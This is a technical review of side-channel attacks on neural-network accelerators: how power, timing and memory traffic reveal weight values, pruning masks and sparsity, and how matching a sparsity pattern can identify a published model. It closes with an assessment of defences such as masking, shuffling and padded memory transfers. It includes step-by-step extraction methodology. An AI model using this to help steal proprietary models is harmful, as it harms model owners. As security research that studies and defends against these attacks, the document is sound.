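The standard way to recover a secret number from power traces is correlation power analysis. The observer records the power while the device processes many known inputs. For each possible value of a weight, the observer calculates the product with each input and predicts the power from it. A common prediction is the number of ones in the product's binary form, known as its Hamming weight. The observer chooses the value whose predictions correlate best with the measured power.

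The table shows the predictions for three possible weights and the inputs 1, 3 and 5.

| Guess for the weight | Products | Ones in each product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The correlation for a zero weight is undefined, because the predictions never change and the formula divides by their standard deviation, which is zero. An observer would have to infer that the weight is zero from the failure of every nonzero guess, but noise or badly aligned traces can also make every guess fail.

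Some power models give the observer more information about zero weights. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, predict the power of most steps from the Hamming distance, the number of bits that flip when a new running sum replaces the old one. Adding a zero product flips no bits for any input, so the power at that step should be lower and steadier than at the steps around it. An observer could also use the Hamming weight of the running sum. Because the sum already varies with the earlier inputs, guessing zero gives a varying series of predictions, identical to the series for the previous step, which the observer can test like those for any other guess.

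Nobody seems to have measured how reliably either approach finds zeros. Horváth and colleagues list 27 physical attacks on neural networks, all meant to recover the architecture, the weights or the inputs rather than the mask.

Very small weights can also look like zeros. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) shows how rounding erases small differences in a running sum. In 16-bit floating point, the representable numbers from 8 to 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If the sum is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the sum stays at 8, just as it would with a zero weight. This confusion should be less common after magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and on chips that keep running sums in a more precise format.

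### Microcontrollers

Weight recovery has worked best on small processors that carry out one operation at a time. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early study using electromagnetic measurements, the correct weight usually stood out from the other candidates. The attack recovered only the leading digits of each weight, since a copy of a network doesn't need exact values. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* applied a similar method to a faster Cortex-M7 microcontroller but left open how to recover biases, the constants added to each sum.

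In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) used operation timings from a power trace rather than correlation. They could see each multiplication, addition and ReLU in the trace, and ReLU took a different time for positive and negative sums. They raised one input until the timing changed, which showed where the sum crossed zero.

One example has nine weights and a bias of 108. With all the other inputs at zero, the input to a weight of −3 makes the sum cross zero at 36, because 108 − (3 × 36) = 0. A positive weight can't produce a crossing from a positive bias. To test for positive weights, the researchers held another input at 200, which lowered the starting sum to −92. Only the zero weight produced no crossing in either round.

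This is reliable in the example because the weights are whole numbers, and even a weight of 1 or −1 moves the sum far enough. Floating-point weights are harder to separate from zero. In the same study's floating-point example, a weight smaller than about 0.001 might not shift the crossing by even one input step.

Maji and colleagues recovered a two-layer digit-recognition network exactly when its weights were fixed-point numbers, and to within 1% when they were floating-point. They also studied networks that skip a multiplication when the weight or the input is zero, and used timing to find which pixels of a handwritten digit were zero. An attacker who supplies nonzero inputs should be able to find zero weights the same way, but they used this timing only to recover images.

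Maji and colleagues used the later timing attack *SparseLeakyNets* to predict how a network would classify its input, so it also does not demonstrate a way to find which individual weights are zero.

### Parallel multipliers and deeper layers

Brosch and colleagues measured how quickly correlation power analysis fails as hardware becomes more parallel. They built an array of processing elements on an FPGA, all receiving the same input but each with its own weight. With one element, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover its first two weights. With eight or more, they could not recover any weight from 100,000 traces. In a noise-free simulation, the limit was about 15 elements.

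The FPGA ran at only 1 MHz for these measurements. At higher speeds, capacitors on the supply line blurred the power of neighbouring cycles together. Most accelerators are much faster and more parallel, so total power is unlikely to reveal their individual weights by this method. A probe held over a small part of the chip might still reveal them, but according to Brosch and colleagues it would have to isolate four or fewer elements on this FPGA.

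The successful attacks on arrays targeted small or simplified designs. Brosch and colleagues report that Yoshida and colleagues recovered the weights from a 3×3 systolic array, a grid of processing elements that pass data to their neighbours, by running several analyses in sequence to reduce the noise. The attack in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021) needed about 20,000 traces for a small dot-product array. Wrong guesses for the first weight correlated almost as well as the right one, so the attack had to test combinations of three weights. On a highly parallel accelerator, Gongye and colleagues could recover only filters with one input channel and one output channel.

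Results for larger designs are consistent with this. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on accelerators, concludes that many of these attacks cannot easily recover weights accurately without very limiting assumptions.

The depth of a network also makes its weights harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who could see the Hamming distance of every running sum without noise. 150,000 such traces were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer image network exactly, whereas fewer than ten reveal a full AES key. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million traces.

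Part of the reason is that values vary less in deeper layers, which makes the weights harder to distinguish. Photographs worked better than random inputs because they kept the deeper values more varied. Artificial inputs that are mostly zeros are ideal for separating weights in the first layer, but they may leave the values in later layers with too little variety.

Only 5,000 noise-free traces were needed to make a copy that classified images about as accurately as the original. Such a copy could still have the wrong mask, because replacing a zero with a tiny weight changes the mask but has little effect on accuracy.

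### Counting zeros in memory traffic

Some accelerators leave out zero activations when they write a layer's outputs to external memory. Someone monitoring the connection to that memory can then use the amount of data to tell how many outputs are nonzero, even if the data are encrypted.

Hua, Zhang and Suh used this in 2018 to learn about a layer's weights. As *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* explains, the attacker adjusts an input until an output changes from zero to nonzero. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the bias is −2. ReLU keeps the output at zero until the input exceeds 4, because 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0. The attacker learns that the weight divided by the bias is −1/4, but not the value of either.

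All the weights in a filter share one bias, so these ratios reveal the whole filter up to an unknown scale. The scale doesn't affect the mask, because a zero weight stays zero at any scale. If changing an input never changes the output, the weight on that input is zero or very small. If the chip writes each filter's outputs to a separate part of memory, the attacker can also distinguish filters that run in parallel, which is impossible from a total power reading.

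The chip prunes zero activations, not zero weights, though reviews often describe this as an attack on "zero pruning". The attack works even on a network with no zero weights. The same researchers also used memory traffic to narrow AlexNet's architecture to 24 candidates.

Architecture attacks of that kind rely on the size of each layer's data, which is harder to read when the chip compresses the data. Dingqing Yang and colleagues designed HuffDuff, an attack published in 2023, for pruned networks on sparse accelerators. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe and re-create it in *SparseLock* (2023). The attacker sends an image with a single nonzero pixel, counts the nonzero outputs, and repeats this with the pixel in other places. When the pixel is near an edge, part of the filter never meets it, so the count changes. The attacker can work out the filter's size from how far the pixel is from the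 edge when the count stops changing.

The counts at the edges also depend on where the zeros are. In the examples in the table, each filter has three weights, one of them zero, and slides along a row of numbers to produce an output of the same length. The counts are taken before ReLU.

| Filter | Pixel at left end | Pixel in middle | Pixel at right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
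| 3, −2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 3, −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the middle, all three filters give two nonzero outputs, so the count gives only the number of zeros. The two end positions together identify the mask. In a real layer, however, ReLU would also turn the negative outputs into zeros, biases could make other outputs nonzero, and a total count would mix the results of many filters.

HuffDuff recovered the architecture of pruned networks, mainly the filter sizes, but not their masks. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's re-creation, the edge effect was strongest in the first layer of a five-layer network and weakened with depth.

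Both attacks need access to the memory traffic. Lee and colleagues point out that placing the memory in the same package as the processor prevents attacks that tap the connection between them. Many large GPUs are built this way, while small devices with separate memory chips are more exposed.

### Which results apply to power

An evaluator should assume that a power probe can locate zero weights in the first layer of a network running on a microcontroller that performs one operation at a time. *Leaky Nets* identified a zero weight from the timing visible in a power trace, but did not test a pruned network. Code that skips zeros would make them easier to locate, since a missing multiplication shortens the trace at that point.

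The timing attack in *THOR* has no equivalent that uses power measurements. The same comparison of input patterns should work with energy readings, since Asher and colleagues measured about 3 nanojoules less for an AMX operation on zeros. But the difference would be hard to detect, because it adds up to 3 microjoules over 1,000 operations, while a processor drawing 150 watts uses about 3,750 microjoules in the 25 microseconds they take. A shorter run would save more energy than that, but an observer who can detect the shorter run can already use the timing channel.

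No one has shown that the memory attacks work through power either. Writing more data uses more energy, so a probe on the memory's power supply might detect large changes in traffic. But Hua, Zhang and Suh's method depends on noticing when a single output stops being zero, and HuffDuff depends on small differences between counts. A power reading is likely to show these differences far less precisely than the traffic itself does.

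## Matching a sparsity pattern to known pretrained weights

Knowing which weights are zero does not reveal the values of the others. An observer could get those values by using the pattern of zeros to identify the published network the device is running, then downloading its weights. This works only if the device runs a published network and few other published networks share its sparsity pattern.

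### The identification argument

Xiang and colleagues argued in 2019 that developers usually start from an existing architecture and its pretrained weights, because training a network from scratch takes a lot of time and computing power. An observer who knows which weights and pruning methods are in common use would proceed as follows.

1. Download the public weights for each likely architecture and prune them by each common method. The results form the candidate set.
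2. Count the zeros in every candidate.
3. Estimate the target's sparsity from its power use.
4. Find the candidate that matches and take the weights from its file.

This method uses the sparsity pattern to identify a known set of pretrained weights, then takes the weight values from an existing copy instead of measuring them.

A match gives the observer every weight exactly, however large the network. Measuring the weights directly is much harder. Qaiss and colleagues found that even 200,000 noise-free simulated traces were too few to make a working copy of ResNet-18, an image network with 21 layers by their count. They call exact recovery of a full network under realistic conditions an open challenge.

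Xiang and colleagues list the recovery of pretrained weights among their contributions, but their experiment stopped at step 3, and its sparsity settings may not have changed the weights. They did not compare different sets of weights for the same architecture or look up any file. Testing the argument would require taking several published sets of weights for one architecture, each with its own zeros, and counting how often the right file could be identified from the power reading.

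Even a correct match may not provide all the weights. Xiang and colleagues note that developers tend to keep a network's early layers and retrain the final ones for their own task. ResNet-50's final layer holds about 8% of the weights, so if the developer retrained only that layer, the downloaded file would supply the other 92%. AlexNet's last three layers hold about 96%, so if the developer retrained all three, the file would supply only 4%.

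### How much information a match needs

Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits of information, because each bit can at best halve the list and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table shows the most information that different observations could provide.

| What the observer learns | Information |
|---|---|
| One fraction at four possible levels, always right | 2 bits |
| One fraction at four possible levels, right 76% of the time | about 0.8 bits |
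| Fractions for 50 layers at four levels, always right | 100 bits |
| The same 50 fractions, when every candidate has equal sparsity in all layers and at the same level | 0 bits |
| The mask of 64 weights, half of them zero | about 61 bits |

An accuracy of 76% is roughly what the Raspberry Pi classifier achieved. If the four levels are equally common and the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, each wrong answer has a probability of 8%. The information is then

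2 + (0.76 × log₂ 0.76) + 3 × (0.08 × log₂ 0.08) ≈ 0.82 bits

This is roughly equivalent to shortening the list from 1,000 candidates to 565. A perfect reading would shorten it to 250, which corresponds to 2 bits of information. Repeating the measurement can correct random errors, but the total information can never exceed those 2 bits.

In practice, the levels are probably not equally common. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 candidates are unpruned and the other 300 are divided equally among the remaining levels. A perfect reading would then provide 1.4 bits on average, and the most likely result, "unpruned", would leave 700 candidates.

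Separate fractions for each layer are much more useful if they vary. With four possible levels per layer, five layers have 1,024 combinations, just enough for each of 1,000 candidates to have a different one. If the combinations were random, the target would share its combination with one other candidate on average. With ten layers, the chance that it shares its combination with any other candidate would fall to about 0.1%.

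A mask contains far more information than is needed for a search of this size. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to place 32 zeros among 64 weights, so the mask of even a tiny part of a layer could distinguish networks pruned from independently trained weights. The *THOR* timing attack located zeros among 64 weights, but nobody has done this by measuring power. A partly correct mask provides much less information, only about 2 bits from 64 weights if each is classified correctly 60% of the time.

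### Zeros in unpruned and quantised networks

Unpruned networks with floating-point weights are hard to tell apart by sparsity because they have few exact zeros. *Low-Bitwidth Floating Point Quantization for Efficient High-Quality Diffusion Models* (2024) found that reducing the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to four bits multiplied the share of zeros by 617. The new share can't exceed 100%, so the original was at most 0.16%. A measured share of zeros near 0% would rule out heavily pruned candidates but would not show which unpruned network was running.

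Sparsity varies more among quantised networks. Tasou and colleagues report that quantisation typically turns 30–65% of weights into zeros. The evidence that best supports identifying a network by its sparsity comes from *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces* (2026), which includes two sets of 4-bit ResNet-18 networks. Depending on the quantisation method, 61–74% of the weights were zero in networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, but only 18–20% in those trained on the larger ImageNet. Even a rough estimate of sparsity would distinguish the two sets.

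Networks trained on the same data would be harder to tell apart. The ImageNet versions differed by little more than one percentage point in their share of zeros. Their zeros might be distributed differently between layers, but for image classifiers the study found a moderate correlation between the shares of zeros per layer that two quantisation methods produced. For a network that increases image resolution, the two methods distributed the zeros quite differently.

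Some language models allow only three weight values, −1, 0 and 1, usually multiplied by a scale factor. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the zeros in 29 such models. The share of weights that were zero ranged from 29.7% to 51.5%, but many models had similar shares. All nine TriLM models, for example, were between 38.7% and 41.0%.

An observer who measured 40% with an error of up to one percentage point could narrow the 29 models to 11. With an error of up to two points, 17 would remain. A reading of 51.5% would narrow them much further, because the nearest other model has 47.1%.

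Size alone would distinguish many of these models. TriLM 190M and Maple 20B both have 40.67% zeros, but Maple has about 100 times as many weights. An estimate of sparsity is most useful for choosing between different weights for the same architecture, because those networks are the same size.

Whether these zeros affect the hardware depends partly on how the software stores them. A common format packs five weights into a byte and uses 1.625 bits per weight in practice, regardless of the number of zeros. Georganas and colleagues propose a format that uses one bit to mark whether a weight is zero and another for the sign of each nonzero weight. The cost per weight is therefore

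2 − z bits

where z is the share of zeros. Near 40% zeros, one more percentage point reduces the weight traffic by about 0.6%. When a model generates text for one user at a time, the speed of memory usually limits the running time. The proposed format could therefore reveal the share of zeros through memory traffic and time, even on a chip that multiplies by zero like any other number.

### Uniform and layer-by-layer pruning

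Many methods for pruning language models are designed to remove the same fraction of weights from every layer. According to *PALS* (2026), methods such as Wanda with a 50% target prune each of LLaMA-2's 32 layers to exactly 50% sparsity. Every network pruned this way with the same architecture and target would have the same layer-by-layer sparsities.

Measuring smaller parts of each layer may not help. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a method that removes an equal share of every weight matrix in the main layers and leaves the embeddings and output layer unpruned. In a model with seven matrices in each of 32 layers, an observer who measured the sparsity of all 224 matrices perfectly would get the same number each time. A related method, Pruner-Zero, removes an equal share of every row, which contains all the weights for one output.

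Pruner-Zero does not fix the number of zeros in each column (the weights that multiply one input). An observer who could make one input nonzero at a time, as in the mask attacks described earlier, might still find differences in these counts. In a layer with 64 outputs and half its weights zero at random, an exact count for one column gives about 4 bits of information. Nobody appears to have tried to identify a network this way.

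Other methods prune layers unequally. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) ranks weights across the whole network and removes the lowest, so some parts lose many more than others. These differences grew as overall sparsity increased. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the shares of weights remaining in each part rose from 0.32 to 0.86 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 0.46 to 0.98 for LLaMA-2-7B.

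How easily an observer could detect these differences depends on the chip. If an average of 50% of the weights remain, a coefficient of 0.32 corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If only 10% remain, a coefficient of 0.86 corresponds to 8.6 points. Running time on a chip that skips zeros depends on the remaining share, so the network with 10% remaining would show larger relative differences between layers, though its absolute differences in power would be smaller on a zero-gating chip.

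Uneven patterns are not necessarily unique, because similar networks may be uneven in similar ways. *GroupMask* (2026) learns a separate share for each weight matrix. About half the variation in these shares was between types of matrix, and in the deeper layers the attention matrices received much smaller shares than the feed-forward matrices. If other networks of the same type follow this pattern, it would do little to identify which one is running, and fifty layers would provide far less than 100 bits of identifying information.

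The pruning method also affects the pattern. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows that different ways of ranking weights distribute the zeros differently across layers, even in the same model (OPT-125M) at the same overall sparsity (90%). The observer's candidates must therefore include the right pruning method and settings as well as the right weights. A developer who privately prunes a public network may create a pattern that no published file has.

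Patterns designed for hardware can remove these differences. In a 4:8 pattern, four of every eight weights are nonzero. *Dynamic Hybrid Sparse Pruning via Fine-grained Sensitivity Allocation for Large Language Models* (2026) found that LSA and DLP, two methods designed to vary sparsity by layer, produced the uniform pattern at this granularity, while a third, AlphaPruning, still produced a mixture.

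With 2:4 sparsity, the mask of just 16 weights has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible arrangements, so it could in principle distinguish 1,000 candidates, but the overall fraction of zeros is normally 50% for all of them. That fraction can vary in ternary networks because, as *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) notes, an N:M pattern sets only a maximum number of nonzero weights. Rounding could turn some of the remaining weights into zeros and raise the fraction above 50%, but this would not shorten the calculation on 2:4 circuits.

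### Fine-tuned copies

A developer who fine-tunes a pruned network usually keeps the removed weights at zero, since restoring them would undo the savings. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) describes this workflow for heavily pruned Llama models. If two companies fine-tune the same pruned model this way, one for medical questions and the other for legal questions, their networks will have different weights but the same mask.

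Even a perfectly precise measurement of weight sparsity cannot distinguish these copies. Their power use may still differ slightly because their nonzero weights have different bits and produce different activations. Quantising the copies afterwards could also round different weights to zero. But an observer who relies only on the original mask can identify the shared base model, not the specific copy.

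This may be enough for someone who wants a similar network for preparing an attack, but not for an owner who needs to know that a device is running a particular version. Someone could replace that version with a copy that has the same zeros but behaves differently.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices whose product is added to a large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as the original. If the software keeps the adapter separate, the original mask remains and the device does slightly more work. That extra work could reveal that an adapter is present, but two adapters of the same size would normally require the same number of MACs.

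If the developer merges the adapter into the original matrix without reapplying the mask, the merge fills in the pruned positions, because the product of the adapter's two small matrices rarely contains exact zeros.

Identifying the base model could also make a direct attack on the remaining weights easier. *Kraken* (2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks on neural networks, points out that an attacker does not need to extract every weight when the target is an open model fine-tuned with LoRA. The attacker could download the base model and try to extract only what fine-tuning changed.

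### When the true model is outside the candidate set

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of networks always outputs one of them, even when the device is running a network that isn't on the list. An observer's trust in a match should therefore depend on how likely other networks are to have the same sparsity pattern.

Suppose an observer has ten candidate networks and thinks there is an 80% chance that the target is one of them, or 8% for each. The measured pattern matches only candidate A. If A were running, the measurement would produce this match 90% of the time.

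Suppose first that the observer measured only the overall fraction and that A has a popular setting, which half of the unlisted networks also have. The probability that the device is running A is

(0.08 × 0.9) / (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 42%

The match makes A much more likely than it was, but the device is still more likely to be running an unlisted network. A more detailed pattern changes this result, provided there are no fine-tuned copies.

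| What the observer measured | Chance that an unlisted network matches | Probability that A is running |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fraction, at a popular setting | 50% | 42% |
| Detailed list of fractions by layer | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| The same list, but a quarter of the unlisted probability is for copies of A with the same mask | 90% for copies, 0.1% for others | 61% |

In the last case, A and its copies have the same zeros, so better measurements would barely help and the observer needs other evidence. If the observer can see the device's outputs, they can run the same inputs through the downloaded file and compare the results. This can distinguish fine-tuned copies, but it may make the power measurement unnecessary, because the observer could compare the outputs of every candidate this way. Sparsity is more useful when the observer can't see the outputs or sees only a simple decision that many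 networks would share.

An owner checking a device already knows which network should be running. If they have measured that network on the same device, a clearly different sparsity pattern is good evidence that something has changed, but a matching pattern is weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

### Identifying a network without using its zeros

Later studies have identified networks from power or timing without estimating sparsity. Their accuracy can be high, but most candidate networks differ in architecture, so these results do not show that the same signals could identify a particular set of weights.

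*Energon* identified language models from the power and temperature readings that an NVIDIA A40 GPU reports to ordinary users. The researchers recorded about seven readings a second for two minutes while the GPU repeatedly ran one of eight published models. They identified the model's family 89% of the time on average. They then identified the number of attention heads within the T5 family and the number of layers within the Meta family, both with 100% accuracy. These differences in architecture change the amount of work the GPU does. The researchers did not compare two sets of weights for the same architecture.

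In the power study on the Jetson Nano, *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel*, the best success rate fell from 96.7% to 87.5% when the target might not be in the candidate set. The size of such a drop depends on how many networks from outside the set a test includes and how closely they resemble those in it. The study describes its targets as various types of model, which suggests that they differ in architecture. It does not report telling apart different sets of weights for the same architecture.

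*EZClone* (Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) identified 36 image-recognition architectures from the output of a GPU profiling tool. The tool records how long the GPU spends on each type of operation, along with its clock speed, power and temperature. The best classifiers made no errors when they used the operation times. When they used only the clock speed, power and temperature, the highest accuracy on new profiles was 60%.

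The classifiers still worked when the weights changed. Weiss and colleagues trained them on profiles of networks trained on ImageNet, then tested them on profiles of the same architectures trained on CIFAR-10. With the 25 most useful timing features, several classifiers made no errors. Some also made no errors after the researchers pruned the CIFAR-10 networks to 50%. Weiss and colleagues had expected this because PyTorch, which they used, does not skip multiplications by pruned weights.

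This helps if the aim is to identify an architecture, but it suggests that the timing features contain little information about which weights are running. It doesn't prove this, because the researchers chose the features for their ability to distinguish architectures. The method also depended on the hardware. When they trained on one GPU model and tested on another, the highest accuracy was 75%.

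*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) came closest to comparing different weights for the same architecture. It used a timing channel on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. The observer measured delays in moving data between the processor's memory and the GPU's while another user's language model ran on a separate part of the GPU. The best classifier picked the right candidate out of 20 94% of the time. Accuracy was 72% when training used one cloud provider's machine and testing used another's.

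Two of the 20 models, Qwen3-0.6B and Kurakura AI's *Luth-0.6B-Instruct*, have the same architecture. Kurakura AI made Luth, a French version of Qwen3-0.6B, by fine-tuning all the weights and merging the result with the original model. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report only averages over all 20 models, so their results do not show whether the classifier could distinguish these two. If it had identified the other 18 perfectly and guessed between this pair, its accuracy would have been 95%, slightly higher than the actual result.

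The list also omits closely related models. *Qwen3-0.6B-Fr*, published by bknyaz, is another version of Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on parts of the same French dataset. If a device were running this model, a classifier limited to those 20 models would misidentify it.

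## Hiding sparsity and checking that it is hidden

A defence can remove the differences in power use that zeros cause, or make them harder to measure. Most published defences aim to protect weight values or the network's inputs. Nobody seems to have tested one against an attempt to estimate weight sparsity from power, so the entries below are inferences from how each defence works.

| Defence | Overall fraction | Fraction in each layer | Mask |
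|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by every zero | Hidden in running time, not in power | Same | Same |
| Fixed response time | Hidden from remote users if the wait is long enough, not from a power meter | Same | Same |
| Keeping Intel AMX active | Probably hidden in running time | Same | Same |
| Balanced logic, no skipping | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Masking every weight | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden from simpler attacks |
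| Shuffling within each layer | Not hidden | Not hidden | Harder to find |
| Added noise | Harder to measure | Harder to measure | Harder to find |
| Restricted power readings | Hidden from software, not from a probe | Same | Same |
| Equal sparsity in every layer | Not hidden | Adds nothing to the overall fraction | Not hidden |

### Doing all the work

The most direct defence is for the hardware to multiply by zero like any other number. Asher and colleagues estimate that disabling zero-skipping on AMX would increase energy per operation by up to 25% and double the latency. The energy figure comes from the earlier comparison of all-zero and all-one operands. If zero-skipping saves energy in proportion to the number of zeros, disabling it would increase energy by about 11% when half the values are zero. The doubled latency is hard to reconcile with the *THOR* measurements, in which runs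 without zeros took only 39% longer than runs with all zeros.

Processing zeros instead of skipping them evens out the running time but not necessarily the power, because even dense hardware can use less power when it multiplies by zero. Maji and colleagues similarly warn that their software defences for microcontrollers stop timing attacks but may leave the device open to statistical power analysis.

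Balanced logic removes the remaining difference in switching. In one version, each bit travels on a pair of wires, and exactly one wire switches in every cycle, whatever the bit's value. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists a larger chip and higher latency as drawbacks. The designer has to build balanced logic into the chip from the start, and it hides zeros only if the chip doesn't skip them.

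Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings of Asher and colleagues but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended defences in software. One option is to store a tiny nonzero value in place of each zero, so that a chip that skips only exact zeros skips nothing. But with 8-bit weights, the smallest nonzero value may be large enough to change the network's answers. The developer also loses the benefit of pruning. For language-model software that takes advantage of zero activations, *SparSEEty* (2026) puts the lost speedup at up to a factor of two.

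### Evening out the time

Asher and colleagues prefer to leave zero-skipping on and delay every answer until the longest possible running time has passed. This reduced performance by an average of 7.24% across their three types of hardware. The device needs little more than idle power while it waits.

That figure is for hiding differences between inputs to the same network. The longest running time still depends on how heavily the developer pruned the network, so the fixed response time could reveal weight sparsity. To prevent this, the service would have to wait as long as an unpruned network takes. On the skipping chip from the earlier example, a layer with 70% zeros would then take 1 millisecond instead of 0.3.

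A fixed response time can make pruning easier to detect from power. If that chip runs without pauses, it draws 150 milliwatts at any sparsity. If the response time is fixed and half the weights are zero, the chip works for 0.5 milliseconds at 150 milliwatts and then waits for 0.5 milliseconds at 50 milliwatts, so the average falls to 100 milliwatts. A slow meter that showed no difference without the delay would then reveal the pruning. Dummy calculations could fill the wait, but they would use up the energy that pruning saved.

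AMX can be defended with less overhead, because the *THOR* attack depends on the unit having recently been idle. Dizani and colleagues propose keeping it active through a microcode update or a software patch. They measured 2.59–12.33% more power, depending on how far the unit would otherwise have powered down. Keeping AMX active also makes it run faster, although the extra power could push the processor to its limit sooner. They do not report testing the attack against this defence, and an active unit might still use less energy on zeros.

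Random delays and limits on the number of requests would slow the attack without stopping it, since a patient attacker can average over more responses.

### Masking

Masking splits each secret value into random shares that add up to it. This is unrelated to the mask that records which weights are zero. Suppose a chip does arithmetic modulo 256, so that 256 counts as zero. It could split a zero weight into 173 and 83 in one run and into 40 and 216 in the next. With an input of 5, the first pair gives 865 and 415, which add up to 1,280. That is five times 256, so the chip gets the correct result of zero without multiplying by zero.

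Each share is random whether or not the weight is zero, so the average power at any one moment doesn't depend on the weight. This hides both the sparsity fractions and the pruning mask, as long as the chip splits every weight. Software that drops the pruned weights first and splits only the rest would still do less work for a pruned network.

Masking with two shares at least doubles the number of multiplications, and functions such as ReLU are difficult because the chip must find the sign of a sum without combining the shares. Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2025) report in *MACPruning* that one masked network took 127% more clock cycles than the unprotected version. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* describes a later FPGA design that needed 34.2% fewer flip-flops and 42.6% fewer lookup tables than earlier protected designs. Its developers checked it with up to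 a million traces.

That check covered first-order attacks, which use one moment in the trace at a time. An attacker who combines the power at two moments, one for each share, may still learn the weight. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) cites work on power leakage caused by heat in masked networks, so an evaluator should test a masked chip at more than one temperature.

### Shuffling, noise and restricted readings

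Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications in each run. If a chip shuffles 64 weights evenly, it multiplies a given weight at a given moment in only one run out of 64. Ding and colleagues use a rule that the number of traces an attacker needs grows with the square of the number of shuffled weights, so this attacker would need 4,096 times as many. But shuffling doesn't change the number of zeros, so an observer who adds up the power over the whole layer can still estimate its sparsity.

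Reported overheads vary widely. Ding and colleagues cite an 18% increase in latency for one design. *ShuffleV* (2025), a processor that shuffles its instructions, took 0.39–9.91% longer to run neural networks when choosing from two instructions at a time and 3.88–25.83% longer when choosing from four. *BlackJack* (2023) adds a shuffling circuit to a small Arm chip for 2.46% more area, 3.28% more power and 0.56% more latency. It shuffles in hardware because its developers had found that an attacker could observe software shuffling, learn the order and undo it. *Make Shuffling Great Again* addresses the same weakness with a more resistant version of a standard shuffling algorithm.

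The order must also keep changing. *SparSEEty* recovers prompts by observing which weights a language model fetches from memory. It notes that a random memory layout would hinder this, but that an attacker who can send chosen prompts could still learn a layout that stays fixed between requests.

Added noise makes each trace less informative without removing the signal. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces an observer needs, from 526 to about 2,100 in the earlier example. A noise circuit uses power all the time, while the attacker only has to take more measurements. A filter on the supply line smooths out rapid changes in power, which can hide individual layers, but it leaves the average power unchanged.

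Restricting access to power readings barely affects speed, but it doesn't stop an attacker with a probe or prevent timing attacks. Coarser readings are a compromise that may hide the power use of individual layers but not the average power. *SparLeak* (2026), which describes an attack that uses a GPU's shared memory circuits, similarly notes that restricting monitoring tools blurs the attacker's traces but doesn't remove the underlying leak.

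### Changing the sparsity pattern

A developer can prune every layer to the same fraction so that measuring the layers separately reveals nothing beyond the overall sparsity. A 2:4 pattern also fixes the overall sparsity, so only the mask distinguishes one pruned network from another. Pruning every layer equally lowers accuracy, because some layers tolerate pruning much better than others.

Changing the pattern at random in every run is harder. *SparLeak* concerns language models that save work by attending to only some of the earlier tokens (pieces of text). Replacing 30% of the selected tokens with random ones reduced the attack's success rate on LLaMA3-8B from 90% to 73%, but it also reduced the model's score on ROUGE, which measures how closely its text matches a reference, from 0.48 to 0.16. Random changes to the weight mask might be just as damaging unless the developer trained the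 network to cope with them.

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) trained networks in roughly this way, but to hide weight values. They wanted to protect Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator whose circuits and firmware developers can't change, which rules out masking and shuffling. They trained several versions of each layer that work in any combination, and the device randomly picks one version of each layer for every input.

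A t-score measures leakage by dividing the difference between two groups of traces by the random variation in that difference. A score above 4.5 conventionally counts as a leak. With two versions of each layer in a small digit-recognition network, the second layer's peak score fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's fell only from 155 to 152. With eight versions trained to be as different as possible, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, while the first layer still reached 42.

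The last test used 20,000 traces, and the others used 100,000. Since the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, the last test's score of 42 would have been about 94 with 100,000 traces.

The protected networks took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long to run and lost at most 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. If the versions had zeros in different places, this method could make the mask harder to recover. It would not hide the fraction of zeros unless the versions also differed in sparsity, and even then an observer could measure their average sparsity.

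### SparseLock and memory traffic

*SparseLock*, by Shrivastava and Sarangi, protects the connection between an accelerator and its external memory. It is a response to HuffDuff, described earlier, which counts nonzero outputs in the memory traffic of sparse accelerators. Encryption alone doesn't stop this attack, because compressed data with more zeros take up less space even when encrypted.

SparseLock divides the data into blocks, then compresses and encrypts each one. It packs the blocks into bins of 60 kilobytes and always reads or writes a whole bin, filling any empty space with padding. An observer sees equal-sized transfers, so they cannot tell how many blocks a bin holds or how well each one compressed.

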